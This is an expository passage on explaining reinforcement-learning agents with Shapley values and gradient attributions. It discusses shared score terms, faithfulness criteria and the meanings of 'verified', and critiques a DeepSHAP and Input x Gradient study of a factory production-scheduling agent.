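Beechey and colleagues use the three targets to classify earlier applications of Shapley values to agents. Several research groups had applied SHAP to an agent's value function. The resulting attributions explain the function's predictions, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading them as reasons for the agent's behaviour.

Other groups applied SHAP to the action itself. This works for a steering angle but not for discrete actions, because SHAP averages outputs. If 0 stands for north, 1 for east and 2 for south, the average of north and south is east. Rizzo and colleagues avoided the problem in a study of traffic lights by explaining action probabilities, but they did not specify the distribution that supplied the absent features. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a policy on inputs with some features masked. They limited how many features they masked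 at once to keep training stable, so their values leave out coalitions (subsets of features) that Shapley's formula requires. According to Beechey and colleagues, none of the earlier approaches explained outcomes.

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its return than its x-coordinate. They reasoned that an agent that knows only x may try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which incurs a 10-point penalty. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two numbers. They maintain that their reasoning was not entirely wrong but covered only some of the coalitions. Still, the reasoning had sounded right even though the numbers were wrong, so its plausibility did not expose the error.

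Beechey and colleagues handled another case more carefully. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the return. To explain this, they guessed that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They then calculated behaviour attributions for the action of opening each square. These could have been negative, but they were positive. This corroborates the guess only weakly, because the test compares one Shapley value with another that uses the same method of removal.

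### A term that all action scores share

Many researchers explain the score of the chosen action, which for a deep Q-network is a Q-value. This can give a feature a nonzero attribution even when the feature does not affect which action the agent chooses. Beechey and colleagues show this in a grid world with four squares in two rows and the goal squares above them, where the best action is always north. The Q-value of north is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row, an average of 8.5. For an agent in the lower row, the y-coordinate therefore gets an attribution of −0.5.

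The y-coordinate also changes the scores of other actions. Under this grid's rules, the Q-value of east is 7 in the lower row and 8 in the upper row. North therefore beats east by 1 everywhere, so attributing the difference between their Q-values gives zero to both coordinates. The −0.5 reflects the agent's distance from the goal, which affects both scores equally.

The problem is general. Let S_a(s) be the score of action a in state s, and add the same function h(s) to the score of every action. A greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest score, makes the same choices as before because the ranking is unchanged. Many other agents turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, and these stay the same as well:

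e^(S_a + h) / Σ e^(S_b + h) = e^(S_a) / Σ e^(S_b)

The sums run over all actions b, and the factor e^h cancels. The attributions do change. By the additivity axiom, the Shapley value of feature i for the new score is

φᵢ(S_a + h) = φᵢ(S_a) + φᵢ(h).

Input x Gradient behaves the same way, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Since h can be any function of the state, adding it can raise, lower or reverse the attributions without changing any decision. If h = −S_a for one action a, that action's score and all its attributions become zero in every state.

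Suppose an agent has two actions with the scores

S_A = 2u + w and S_B = w.

The agent prefers A whenever u is positive, whatever the value of w. With u = 1, w = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the attributions are:

| Output explained | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| S_A | 2 | 3 |
| S_A − S_B | 2 | 0 |
| Softmax probability of A | 0.38 | 0 |

For the score S_A, w appears to be the more important feature. The attribution is faithful to that score, since setting w to 0 lowers S_A from 5 to 2. But it also lowers S_B from 3 to 0, so the agent still prefers A by the same margin. The claim that the agent chose A because of w is therefore false, even though the attribution is correct. In the factory, a nearly full buffer might lower the scores of all eight products equally. The fill level would then get a large negative attribution for the chosen product without having influenced the choice.

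In a Q-network, the shared term reflects how good the situation is, and that prediction may be worth explaining. But in a policy network that outputs logits, a training objective that depends only on the action probabilities does not determine the shared term, so two networks with identical policies could give different attributions for the same logit.

Explaining S_A − S_B removes whatever the two scores share and shows only why A was chosen rather than B. With eight products, the chosen one has seven rivals, and a feature may favour it over one rival but count against it relative to another. The claim therefore has to name the rival, for example the product with the second-highest score. Subtracting the mean score also removes any term common to all the scores, but it compares the product with an average rather than a real alternative.

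Explaining the action probability doesn't require choosing another action for comparison, but the probability saturates. If u is 5 in the example, the probability of A is 0.99995 and its slope is close to zero. Input x Gradient then gives u an attribution of 0.0005 for the probability and 10 for the score difference. For a greedy agent, the probability is either 0 or 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Both repairs also assume marginal removal or a fixed baseline. With conditional removal, w can again receive an attribution if it tends to be high when u is high.

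Even a sound attribution of the action probability does not show how much each feature contributes to the return. In one state of another grid world from the 2023 paper, the x-coordinate contributes more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best action, but both contribute equally to the return because knowing x also makes the worst action more likely.

### Comparing action attributions with the return

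Engelhardt and colleagues used six simulated control tasks to test how closely attributions of actions track the return. The agent lands a spacecraft in one task and moves a robot with several joints in the others. The actions are continuous quantities, such as engine thrust or the torque at a joint, so SHAP can explain them directly, one dimension at a time.

Their first experiment concerned the background data for KernelSHAP. They recorded ten episodes per agent, which gave about 1,700 states for the spacecraft and 10,000 for each robot. From these they formed backgrounds of 1 to 1,000 states by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which replaces groups of similar states with their centres. They calculated SHAP values for 1,000 other states and repeated each run five times. They measured error as the root mean squared difference from the SHAP values obtained with 1,000 background states,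 in standard deviations of the actions.

With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background states. Clustering gave smaller errors and took seconds to minutes, while the SHAP calculation took up to several hours. For the spacecraft, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.05 with 100 sampled states and 0.01 with 100 cluster centres. Engelhardt and colleagues consider five background states sufficient because the error is then below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This limit is lenient for ranking features with similar SHAP values.

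The reference values come from the same method and recordings. If KernelSHAP's impossible states distort the attributions, they also distort the reference values, so the measured error can still be small. The experiment therefore measures stability (how soon additional background data stop changing the result) and provides no evidence of faithfulness.

The second experiment compared SHAP with something outside the method. Engelhardt and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its SHAP values over 1,000 states, ignoring their signs. They divided this by the standard deviation of each action dimension and averaged over the dimensions. Ignoring the signs matters because Beechey and colleagues prove that SVERL's signed attributions for behaviour average to zero for every feature over the states an agent visits.

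They then "blinded" the trained agent to one feature at a time by replacing it with its average value, and measured the return over 100 episodes. If important features matter for success, blinding the agent to them should lower the return most, giving a negative correlation between importance and return.

| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Correlation r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 2 | −0.83 | 0.69 |
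| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 | 0.83 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 | 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 | 0.31 |

The prediction held in five tasks, but in HalfCheetah and Ant importance accounted for less than a third of the variation in return. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, hiding any feature from the agent reduced the return drastically, however important the feature was. Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents that each lacked one feature from the start, to test whether the task itself requires every feature. Most of these agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. The original agent had come to depend on features that a differently trained agent could largely do without.

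When the agent lost a feature of low importance and still did badly, the recordings showed the robot falling over or leaving the permitted range of movement. Even a slight change in the action can make a robot fall. Hiding several features at once often ruined performance, even when hiding each one alone did little harm. In Swimmer, an agent that could not observe the angle of its front segment had either very good or very bad episodes. It could still detect when the segment had stopped turning, but it had to guess on which side.

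Importance for the action and importance for the return are different targets, so these exceptions do not show that the SHAP values were wrong, and a strong correlation cannot verify individual attributions. The blinding is closer to a global variant of SVERL from 2023, which hides features in every state the agent visits, than to the explanation of one action. It may also give the agent combinations of inputs it has never encountered, a problem common to all deletion tests. Engelhardt and colleagues did not compare SHAP with a simpler ranking of the features, so it is unclear how much of the correlation is due to SHAP.

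They also warn that a sign change in a plot of SHAP values over time can reflect a change in the action rather than a reversal in the feature's role. In Swimmer, the sideways velocity of the front segment has a large positive SHAP value for one joint's action until around the tenth time step, when the value turns sharply negative. The action itself jumps at that moment, and the SHAP values jump with it because they must add up to the action's difference from its average. Before and after the jump, the feature contributes strongly in the direction of the action.

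### Approximating SVERL for larger problems

Computing an exact SVERL explanation requires evaluating every subset of features and averaging over states for each one. For the Minesweeper agent, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, this means up to 11 billion terms, and Beechey and colleagues place this agent near the limit of exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster method, FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the quantities in all three cooperative games.

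To explain behaviour, one network learns v(C). During training it receives states with some features masked and learns to reproduce the agent's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that look the same after masking, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the value SVERL needs. A second network learns to output the Shapley values, using the same weighted least squares as KernelSHAP. To explain outcomes, a further network estimates the return of an agent that lacks some features in the state to be explained. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the network that outputs the Shapley values.

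Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of their estimates in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for outcome attributions and for the two quantities they depend on. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which would be substantial for a behaviour attribution of 0.25 like those in the road-sign example. Errors also accumulated, because networks trained on an earlier network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

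Beechey and Şimşek also trained the behaviour networks on three much larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and, in the largest, at least 280 billion states. The network for v(C) needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. The final losses were below 0.004, but exact values cannot be computed for games this large. A low loss for the Shapley network shows only that it fits the v(C) network's estimates. The one explanation they present from the largest game gives the unused rows of the board attributions near zero, as they would expect, but this checks only plausibility, and only in a single state.

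A variant of the method drops the network for v(C) and instead draws one matching state at random for each update. In the small game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the hardware or the running times, so the training time in hours is unknown.

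## Why the terms must be fixed before an explanation is tested

"The explanation has been verified" can mean at least four things, and the same attribution can pass under one meaning and fail under another. In the factory state where demand and stock are both 0.2 and the score is demand / stock, Input x Gradient gives stock an attribution of −1.0.

| What "verified" means | What would refute it | Result for the −1.0 |
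|---|---|---|
| Someone calculated the numbers correctly | An independent calculation gives a different number | Passes: 0.2 × −5 is −1.0 |
| The numbers fit an expert's expectation | An attribution has a sign or size the expert did not expect | Fails for a planner who expects low stock to have a positive attribution |
| The agent reacts to an intervention as the numbers imply | Slightly more stock leaves the score unchanged or raises it | Passes: the score falls |
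| Someone has proven a property for all inputs | A single input lacks the property | Fails for "more stock always lowers the score": with zero demand, the score is zero whatever the stock |

Beechey and colleagues' taxi example shows the reverse of the planner's case, because the swapped numbers seemed plausible.

In computer science, verification often means formal proof, but Fischer and colleagues use the word to mean comparing explanations with expectations. They derive hypotheses about the scheduling agent from domain knowledge and the agent's reward, compare them with the attributions, and say that the hypotheses can serve as interpretations "after verification". Under the heading "Falsification of explanations", they report that they could "validate" the explanations this way. The heading is defensible if it refers to a test that the explanations could have failed. But the comparison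 does not change the agent's stock, so it cannot show how the agent would react if the stock changed.

### Methods, explanations and interpretations

"Explanation" is just as ambiguous. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from the literature on explainable AI. Some researchers call an explanation a simpler approximation of the model, and others an assignment of causal responsibility. Several definitions are circular. The paper compares this confusion with early research on adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an input that make a model err. Researchers had not agreed on what counted as an attack, and many proposed defences soon turned out not to work.

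Palacio and colleagues define an *explanation* as the process of describing facts about a model so that a person can understand them. The *method* is how this is done, such as by calculating SHAP values. The output, such as a table of attributions, is the *explanans*. An *interpretation* assigns meaning to the output, and this meaning is what others can contest or try to falsify.

Fischer and colleagues adopt this framework but use "explanation" for the output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps the original usage, in which the algorithm is the explanation and the heat map is the explanans. This difference affects what counts as refuting an explanation. Input x Gradient gives zero when a score has levelled off. That is a fault in the algorithm, but it does not discredit a particular table of attributions from a state where the score is still rising.

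The framework also shows where causal claims come from. Palacio and colleagues hold that SHAP cannot support causal interpretations, partly because it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Fischer and colleagues reach causal interpretations by combining SHAP values with what they know about the factory and the reward. The causal part of "it produced this item because stock was low" therefore comes from their hypothesis and needs a separate test.

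Many researchers use "interpretable" differently, to describe a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. In this sense, a deep network remains uninterpretable however good its attributions are. By contrast, Palacio and colleagues hold that people can interpret any output once they agree on how to read it.

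### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

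Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Better decisions by people who use an explanation do not show that it is faithful either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The argument applies to a trained scheduling agent, though not to models whose workings people already know, such as the formula demand / stock. A planner's approval of the agent's attributions is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

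*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating the faithfulness of explanations an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find one such assumption in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions.

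By one criterion, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Whether Input x Gradient is unfaithful by this criterion can depend on what "predictions" means. Two softmax policy networks have the same action probabilities if their logits differ only by a term shared across actions, but Input x Gradient can explain the logits differently. In that case, the method is unfaithful if "predictions" means the action probabilities, but the criterion does not apply if it means the logits, because the two networks' logits differ.

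*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that list the most important features. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when the model receives only the listed features, so a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are removed, so a large drop is good.

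Suppose a factory agent makes item A with probability 1. One explanation names the last product as the reason, and the other names the stock. The agent's probability of making A with only some of the features is:

| Features the agent keeps | Probability of making A |
|---|---|
| Last product only | 0.6 |
| Stock only | 0.5 |
| Stock and demand | 0.9 |
| Last product and demand | 0.6 |

Keeping only the last product causes a drop of 0.4 and keeping only the stock causes a drop of 0.5, so the last product is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the last product causes a drop of 0.1 and removing the stock causes a drop of 0.4, so the stock is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because the two measures test different properties, not because either result is a measurement error.

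Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. For example, the infidelity measure uses a set of altered inputs, squares the difference between the score change the attributions predict and the actual change for each one, and averages the results. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so anyone who looks long enough will find an input where the explanation fails.

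### Levels of explanation

Some explanations also refer to the agent's objective. *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) adapts a set of levels of explanation from research on animal cognition, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) applies them to reinforcement learning. A *zero-order* explanation describes how an input led to an output, and a *first-order* explanation adds the agent's current objective. Higher levels cover the agent's predictions of what others intend and the cultural expectations it adapts to. A *meta* explanation describes how the explanation itself was produced. Most research addresses only the zero-order level.

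"Low stock raised the score for item A" is a zero-order claim, and a tester can check it by changing the stock input. "The agent made item A to keep final assembly running" is a first-order claim and is harder to test, because an agent that only avoids empty shelves would also make A when its stock is low. A tester could distinguish between these two goals by examining a state where stock of A is low but final assembly does not need A. An agent that serves final assembly should then make something else.

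The objective also has to be specific. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that "goal" has conflicting uses in reinforcement learning, one of which is maximising the return. With that meaning, the explanation "it acted to achieve its goal" fits almost anything a trained agent does.

The word "level" also has another meaning in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), where a Level 1 system gives one type of explanation and a Level 2 system adds another. A system that gives a heat map and a written description of the same decision is therefore Level 2, but its explanations are still zero-order if neither mentions an objective.

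### Two meanings of "reward hypothesis"

In reinforcement-learning theory, the *reward hypothesis* is Richard Sutton's thesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of the agent, including gambles between histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the agent's latest step can represent these preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

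- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or both are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor γ(t).

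The value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on which goals one admits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to the goals this leaves out, such as those with parts that cannot be traded off against each other.

The scheduling problem has such a goal. Fischer and colleagues describe two objectives in strict order of priority, first to minimise idle time in final assembly and then to minimise setup effort. Let A be a week with no idle time and little setup, B a week with no idle time and much setup, and C a week with idle time. Any gamble between A and C that has a chance of C is worse than B, because avoiding idle time comes first. A gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between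 A and C is exactly as good as B, so the strict priority violates continuity.

The agent's reward adds up penalties for criticality, low stock and weighted setup effort. A large enough reduction in setup effort can therefore offset some additional criticality, so the reward only approximates the factory's stated priorities.

Fischer and colleagues use "reward hypotheses" to mean predictions that they derived from the agent's particular reward, for example that low stock of a product should favour making it. An attribution with the wrong sign would count against that prediction but not against Sutton's thesis. Evidence against the thesis would be a goal that no reward can express, which would not affect the prediction. Calling such predictions *reward-based hypotheses* avoids the confusion.

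### Labels and competing taxonomies

Fischer and colleagues used DeepSHAP from the SHAP software and Input x Gradient from Captum, and they call SHAP and Captum "model-agnostic xAI frameworks". Saulières describes model-agnostic methods as ones that treat the agent as a black box. Neither method does this, because DeepSHAP needs the network's layers and Input x Gradient needs its gradients. Fischer and colleagues themselves describe DeepSHAP as specific to deep learning. They distinguish frameworks, meaning software, from the methods in them. "Model-agnostic" is fair for SHAP as a whole, because it also includes KernelSHAP, which treats the agent as a black box, but the term is wrong for the methods they applied.

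Fischer and colleagues had to rebuild the agent's network and copy its weights because the explanation methods could not handle the original format. KernelSHAP needs only the network's outputs, so it could in principle have used the original. Attributions from a rebuilt network describe the agent only if both versions give the same scores. Running both on the same states can check this.

The methods are also hard to classify. Saulières describes three competing schemes and adds a fourth. The right-hand column shows where DeepSHAP attributions for a single decision would probably go.

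| Scheme | What it sorts by | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Scope and timing | Local, post-hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance, learning process or long-term policy | Feature importance |
| Dazeley and colleagues, simplified | Perception or action | Perception |
| Saulières | What the method explains (policy, sequence or action) and how | Action |

These classifications are compatible, but each leaves out something a test needs. For example, "local, post-hoc" does not specify whether the attributions explain a Q-value or an action probability. The same tool can also fall into more than one category. Saulières classifies summaries of an agent's critical states as explanations of the whole policy, even when they come from SHAP. Saulières also acknowledges using "explanation" loosely, for both post-hoc accounts and agents that are transparent by design.

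### Different audiences and a minimum report

There is a good case against a single vocabulary. Palacio and colleagues want explainers to use terms their audience knows. Fischer and colleagues put their hypotheses into plain language so that planners do not have to study dozens of plots. Shanklin and colleagues go further, arguing that the setting can justify different criteria of faithfulness. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. They find that the setting justifies some choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons but leaves others open.

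Rewording an explanation does no harm if the claim stays the same. If an engineer finds that more stock lowers a product's score, but tells a planner that the agent made the product "because stock was low", the claim has changed. The planner may conclude that the agent would have made something else if stock had been higher, which the engineer did not test.

A minimum report would therefore let both readers see what someone tested. Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices and want researchers to report the assumptions behind their results. The choices are what a feature's absence means, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing contributions back through the network. Not every method involves all five. This information lets others repeat the calculation, but a test of an interpretation needs more. For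 the factory example, a report could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and output | Original network; score for this product |
| Attribution | Shapley value of stock, +0.45; baseline demand 0.1, stock 0.5 |
| Interpretation | The low stock raised this product's score |
| State covered | Demand 0.2, stock 0.2 |
| Meaning of "verified" | The score reacts to an intervention as predicted |
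| Test | Set the stock input to 0.5 and leave demand at 0.2 |
| Refuting observation, chosen beforehand | The score stays the same or rises |
| Result | The score falls from 1 to 0.4 |

To test the planner's conclusion as well, the report would need the scores of all eight products before and after the change. If this product still had the highest score after the change, that would refute the conclusion.

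## Checking attributions against domain knowledge and reward in a production-scheduling agent

In their August 2024 study of the scheduling agent, Fischer and colleagues write down their reward-based hypotheses before interpreting the attributions. If the attributions don't match a hypothesis, the fault may lie in the hypothesis, the attribution method or the agent.

### The factory and the agent

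One pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product and puts them into a buffer with limited space. Four final-assembly stations take products out of the buffer, each following its own fixed schedule. If the next product on a station's schedule is not in the buffer, the station stands idle until it arrives. Switching pre-assembly from one product to another requires setup effort, and the amount depends on which product follows which.

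The agent has eight actions, one per product, and each action starts a lot of 50 units. Each product has three demand and stock inputs: net demand for the next 24 hours, net demand for the rest of the planning period, and how long the product's stock would last if pre-assembly stopped making it. In the results below, "stock" means this last input.

The factory's main aim is to avoid idle time, but the reward instead penalises criticality, the 24-hour net demand divided by the stock, because earlier work on this agent had found that criticality gives a richer learning signal. A product becomes critical before a station runs out of it, whereas idle time appears only afterwards. The reward also includes a penalty when any product's stock falls below 30 minutes and a weighted penalty for setup effort. Criticality is not one of the inputs, so the network has to compute it from demand and stock.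 Fischer and colleagues assume that it learned to do so.

The agent was trained on six different weeks in random order, each with its own demand and buffer sizes, to make its policy more robust.

### What the agent produced

Fischer and colleagues designed the main data set, which is synthetic, to resemble real production without revealing the manufacturer's figures. It has 103 rows and 35 columns, although one plot's caption mentions 113 decisions. The 33 inputs and the chosen action account for only 34 of the columns.

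The agent made only products 1, 5, 7 and 8. It started with product 5, made four lots of product 8 and a few of product 7, and returned to product 5. Around the fiftieth decision it made a run of product 1. It then made 33 lots of product 5 in a row and finished with nine lots of product 8. It changed products only six times. It made product 5 more than five times as often as product 8, which was the second most frequent with 13 lots.

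| Product | Mean net demand, next 24 hours | Mean net demand, rest of planning period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.857 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 0 | 0, or almost 0 |

These scaled figures show that the agent made only products with some net demand in the next 24 hours. The other four products had mostly full stocks, while product 5 had the lowest average stock. The whole buffer stayed more than three-quarters full. Its fill level rose steadily in the second half, when final assembly slowed and pre-assembly stocked up on products for later. Fischer and colleagues therefore consider roughly the first 60 decisions the critical phase, in which the agent had to balance urgent demand against setup effort.

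Fischer and colleagues computed the attributions on their rebuilt network, which had copied weights but disagreed with the original in 5 cases, or about 5% of the decisions. They call this noise, but an exact copy should give the same output for the same input. They do not report which decisions differed. The product changes only six times, so a few mismatches at those points would matter much more than the same number within the long run of product 5.

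### The predictions

Fischer and colleagues derive two hypotheses from the reward. The *criticality hypothesis* is that high net demand for a product and low stock of it favour making it, while high demand for other products or low stock of them counts against it. The *setup hypothesis* is that the agent is more likely to make a product it has just made, because this avoids a changeover.

| Input | Predicted effect on the chance of making product X | Hypothesis |
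|---|---|---|
| High net demand for X | Raises it | Criticality |
| High stock of X | Lowers it | Criticality |
| High net demand for another product | Lowers it | Criticality |
| High stock of another product | Raises it | Criticality |
| X was the last product | Raises it, unless another product is critical | Setup |

The hypotheses can conflict. If no other product is urgent, the agent may continue with a product that has plenty of stock to avoid a changeover. If another product becomes critical, having just made X may count against making it again. Fischer and colleagues state these exceptions in advance, but the exceptions also make the hypotheses harder to refute.

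We can also expect from the production record that inputs about products the agent made matter more than inputs about products it never made. Fischer and colleagues examined the order of production, the stocks and the demand, formed their hypotheses, and then compared these with attributions for the same decisions.

### The switch to product 8

The paper's main example of the criticality hypothesis is a switch from product 5 to product 8. The rows below are consecutive in the paper's table.

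| Product made | Net demand, next 24 hours | Stock | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.522 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 1.098 |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.222 | 0.716 |

Product 5 had no net demand for the next 24 hours and a fair amount of stock, so its criticality was zero. Product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and a stock of 0.174, so its criticality was 0.191 / 0.174 = 1.098. According to Fischer and colleagues, the agent therefore accepted the setup effort and switched to product 8. As it made more of product 8, the stock grew and the criticality fell. Demand and stock have separate scales, so a criticality above 1 does not mean that demand exceeded supply.

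The example fits the hypothesis but lacks the comparison the explanation needs, because each row describes only the product the agent made. It is unclear how critical product 8 was while the agent was still making product 5, or how critical product 5 was when the agent switched. The second row also has a 0 for "the last product was product 5", although product 5 had come just before. Either this entry is wrong or the rows describe the factory after each lot. In the second case, the agent decided to switch in the state the first row describes, and that row omits the criticality of product 8.

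For the setup hypothesis, Fischer and colleagues show four consecutive lots of product 5. The product's criticality falls from 0.887 to 0.732 over these lots, so it was urgent throughout. The criticality hypothesis could therefore explain the run just as well. The lot of product 5 with zero criticality in the table above may be a better example, if no other product was urgent at the time.

### What DeepSHAP found

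Fischer and colleagues applied DeepSHAP to all the decisions and drew a summary plot for each of the eight actions. Each plot has a row of dots for every input, with one dot per decision. A dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the input was high or low. If the dots for high stock have negative SHAP values and those for low stock have positive ones, high stock counted against the action and low stock in its favour.

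The plot for product 5, which has the most data, matches the predictions best. Low stock of product 5 favours making it, and so does having made it last. Full stocks of products 1, 7 and 8 also favour it, while high 24-hour demand for product 8 counts against it. The exceptions are individual decisions in which the inputs for "product 8 came last" and "product 1 came last" have the opposite effect, in two cases each.

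For product 1, low stock and a previous lot of the same product both favour production, as predicted. For product 7, only half of each predicted pattern appears. Full stock counts against production, but empty stock has SHAP values close to zero, and a previous lot of product 7 appears to favour another in only one decision. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the small number of lots. Product 8's own stock has the predicted effect, but a previous lot of product 8 appears to favour another in only a few decisions.

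The result for product 8 is also surprising, because high demand for product 1 over the rest of the planning period favours making product 8, the opposite of what the criticality hypothesis implies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that product 8 was more urgent in the short term at those moments. This may be right, and they could have checked it by comparing the two products' 24-hour demand and stock in those decisions.

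The attributions for the previous product raise a similar difficulty. A previous lot of product 5 counts towards making product 1 but against making product 8. Fischer and colleagues consider both results consistent with the order of production. But the agent started runs of both products only directly after product 5, so the order does not explain why the signs differ. Continuing with product 5 would have avoided a changeover in both cases, so the setup hypothesis fits the result for product 8 better than the result for product 1.

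The results support the stock part of the criticality hypothesis more than the demand part. Fischer and colleagues mention no effect of a product's own 24-hour demand when they describe the DeepSHAP results for the four products made this week. The hypothesis still passes because they worded it as high demand "and/or" low stock, rather than requiring both.

For the four products that the agent never made, most SHAP values are close to zero. Fischer and colleagues take this as support for their expectation that unproduced products should matter less. But that expectation was about inputs describing these products, and the near-zero values are for the actions of making them. The stock of a product that the agent never makes can still affect the choice between other products.

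### What Input x Gradient found

For Input x Gradient, Fischer and colleagues list the ten inputs with the largest attributions for each action. These are the values for making product 5, with the signs that the hypotheses predict:

| Input | Attribution | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of product 5 | −0.17 | − |
| Stock of product 8 | +0.12 | + |
| Product 5 came last | +0.10 | + |
| Planning-period demand for product 5 | +0.08 | + |
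| Stock of product 1 | +0.07 | + |
| Stock of product 6 | −0.06 | + |
| 24-hour demand for product 8 | −0.05 | − |
| Planning-period demand for product 8 | −0.04 | − |
| Stock of product 3 | +0.03 | + |
| Stock of product 4 | −0.02 | + |

The −0.17 for the product's own stock agrees with the hypothesis, because Input x Gradient gives a negative value when more stock would make the action less likely. Eight of the ten signs match. One exception is the stock of product 6, which Fischer and colleagues mistakenly count as a match. They write that high stock of product 6 supported making product 5, but its attribution is −0.06. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.05 for the 24-hour demand for product 8, which they cite in support of the criticality hypothesis. It also conflicts with the expectation that unproduced products should matter less.

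The +0.08 attribution for planning-period demand also needs careful interpretation. This input averages exactly 1.000 over the whole data set, so if 1 is the top of its scale, it had the same value at every decision. The attribution would then describe how the network would respond to a change that never occurred in the data.

The main results for all four products that the agent made are:

| Product made | Its own stock | Same product came last | Strongest effect of another product's stock |
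|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.03 (product 5) |
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.12 (product 8) |
| 7 | −0.04 | Not in the top ten | +0.07 (product 8) |
| 8 | −0.18 | Not in the top ten | +0.13 (product 5) |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that Input x Gradient supports both hypotheses for products 1 and 5. They find some support for the criticality hypothesis for products 7 and 8, but consider the attributions too low to be conclusive. This is reasonable for product 7, whose largest value is 0.07, but puzzling for product 8, whose own stock has an attribution of −0.18, the largest in magnitude in any of their tables.

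The setup hypothesis lacks support for product 8, but the attribution method may be partly responsible. Input x Gradient gives an attribution of zero whenever an input is zero, and the input "product 8 came last" is zero for nearly 90% of the decisions. If the tables contain averages over all decisions, as seems likely, a strong effect in the remaining cases would almost disappear.

Fischer and colleagues do not specify whether they explained the network's logits or its action probabilities, but the attributions suggest probabilities. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so an input that makes one product more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. Each input's attributions should therefore add up to zero across the eight products. For the stock of product 8, they are −0.178 for making product 8, +0.12 for product 5, +0.067 for product 7 and −0.019 for product 3,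 which add up to about −0.01. The remaining values are too small to appear in the top ten. The other inputs give similar results.

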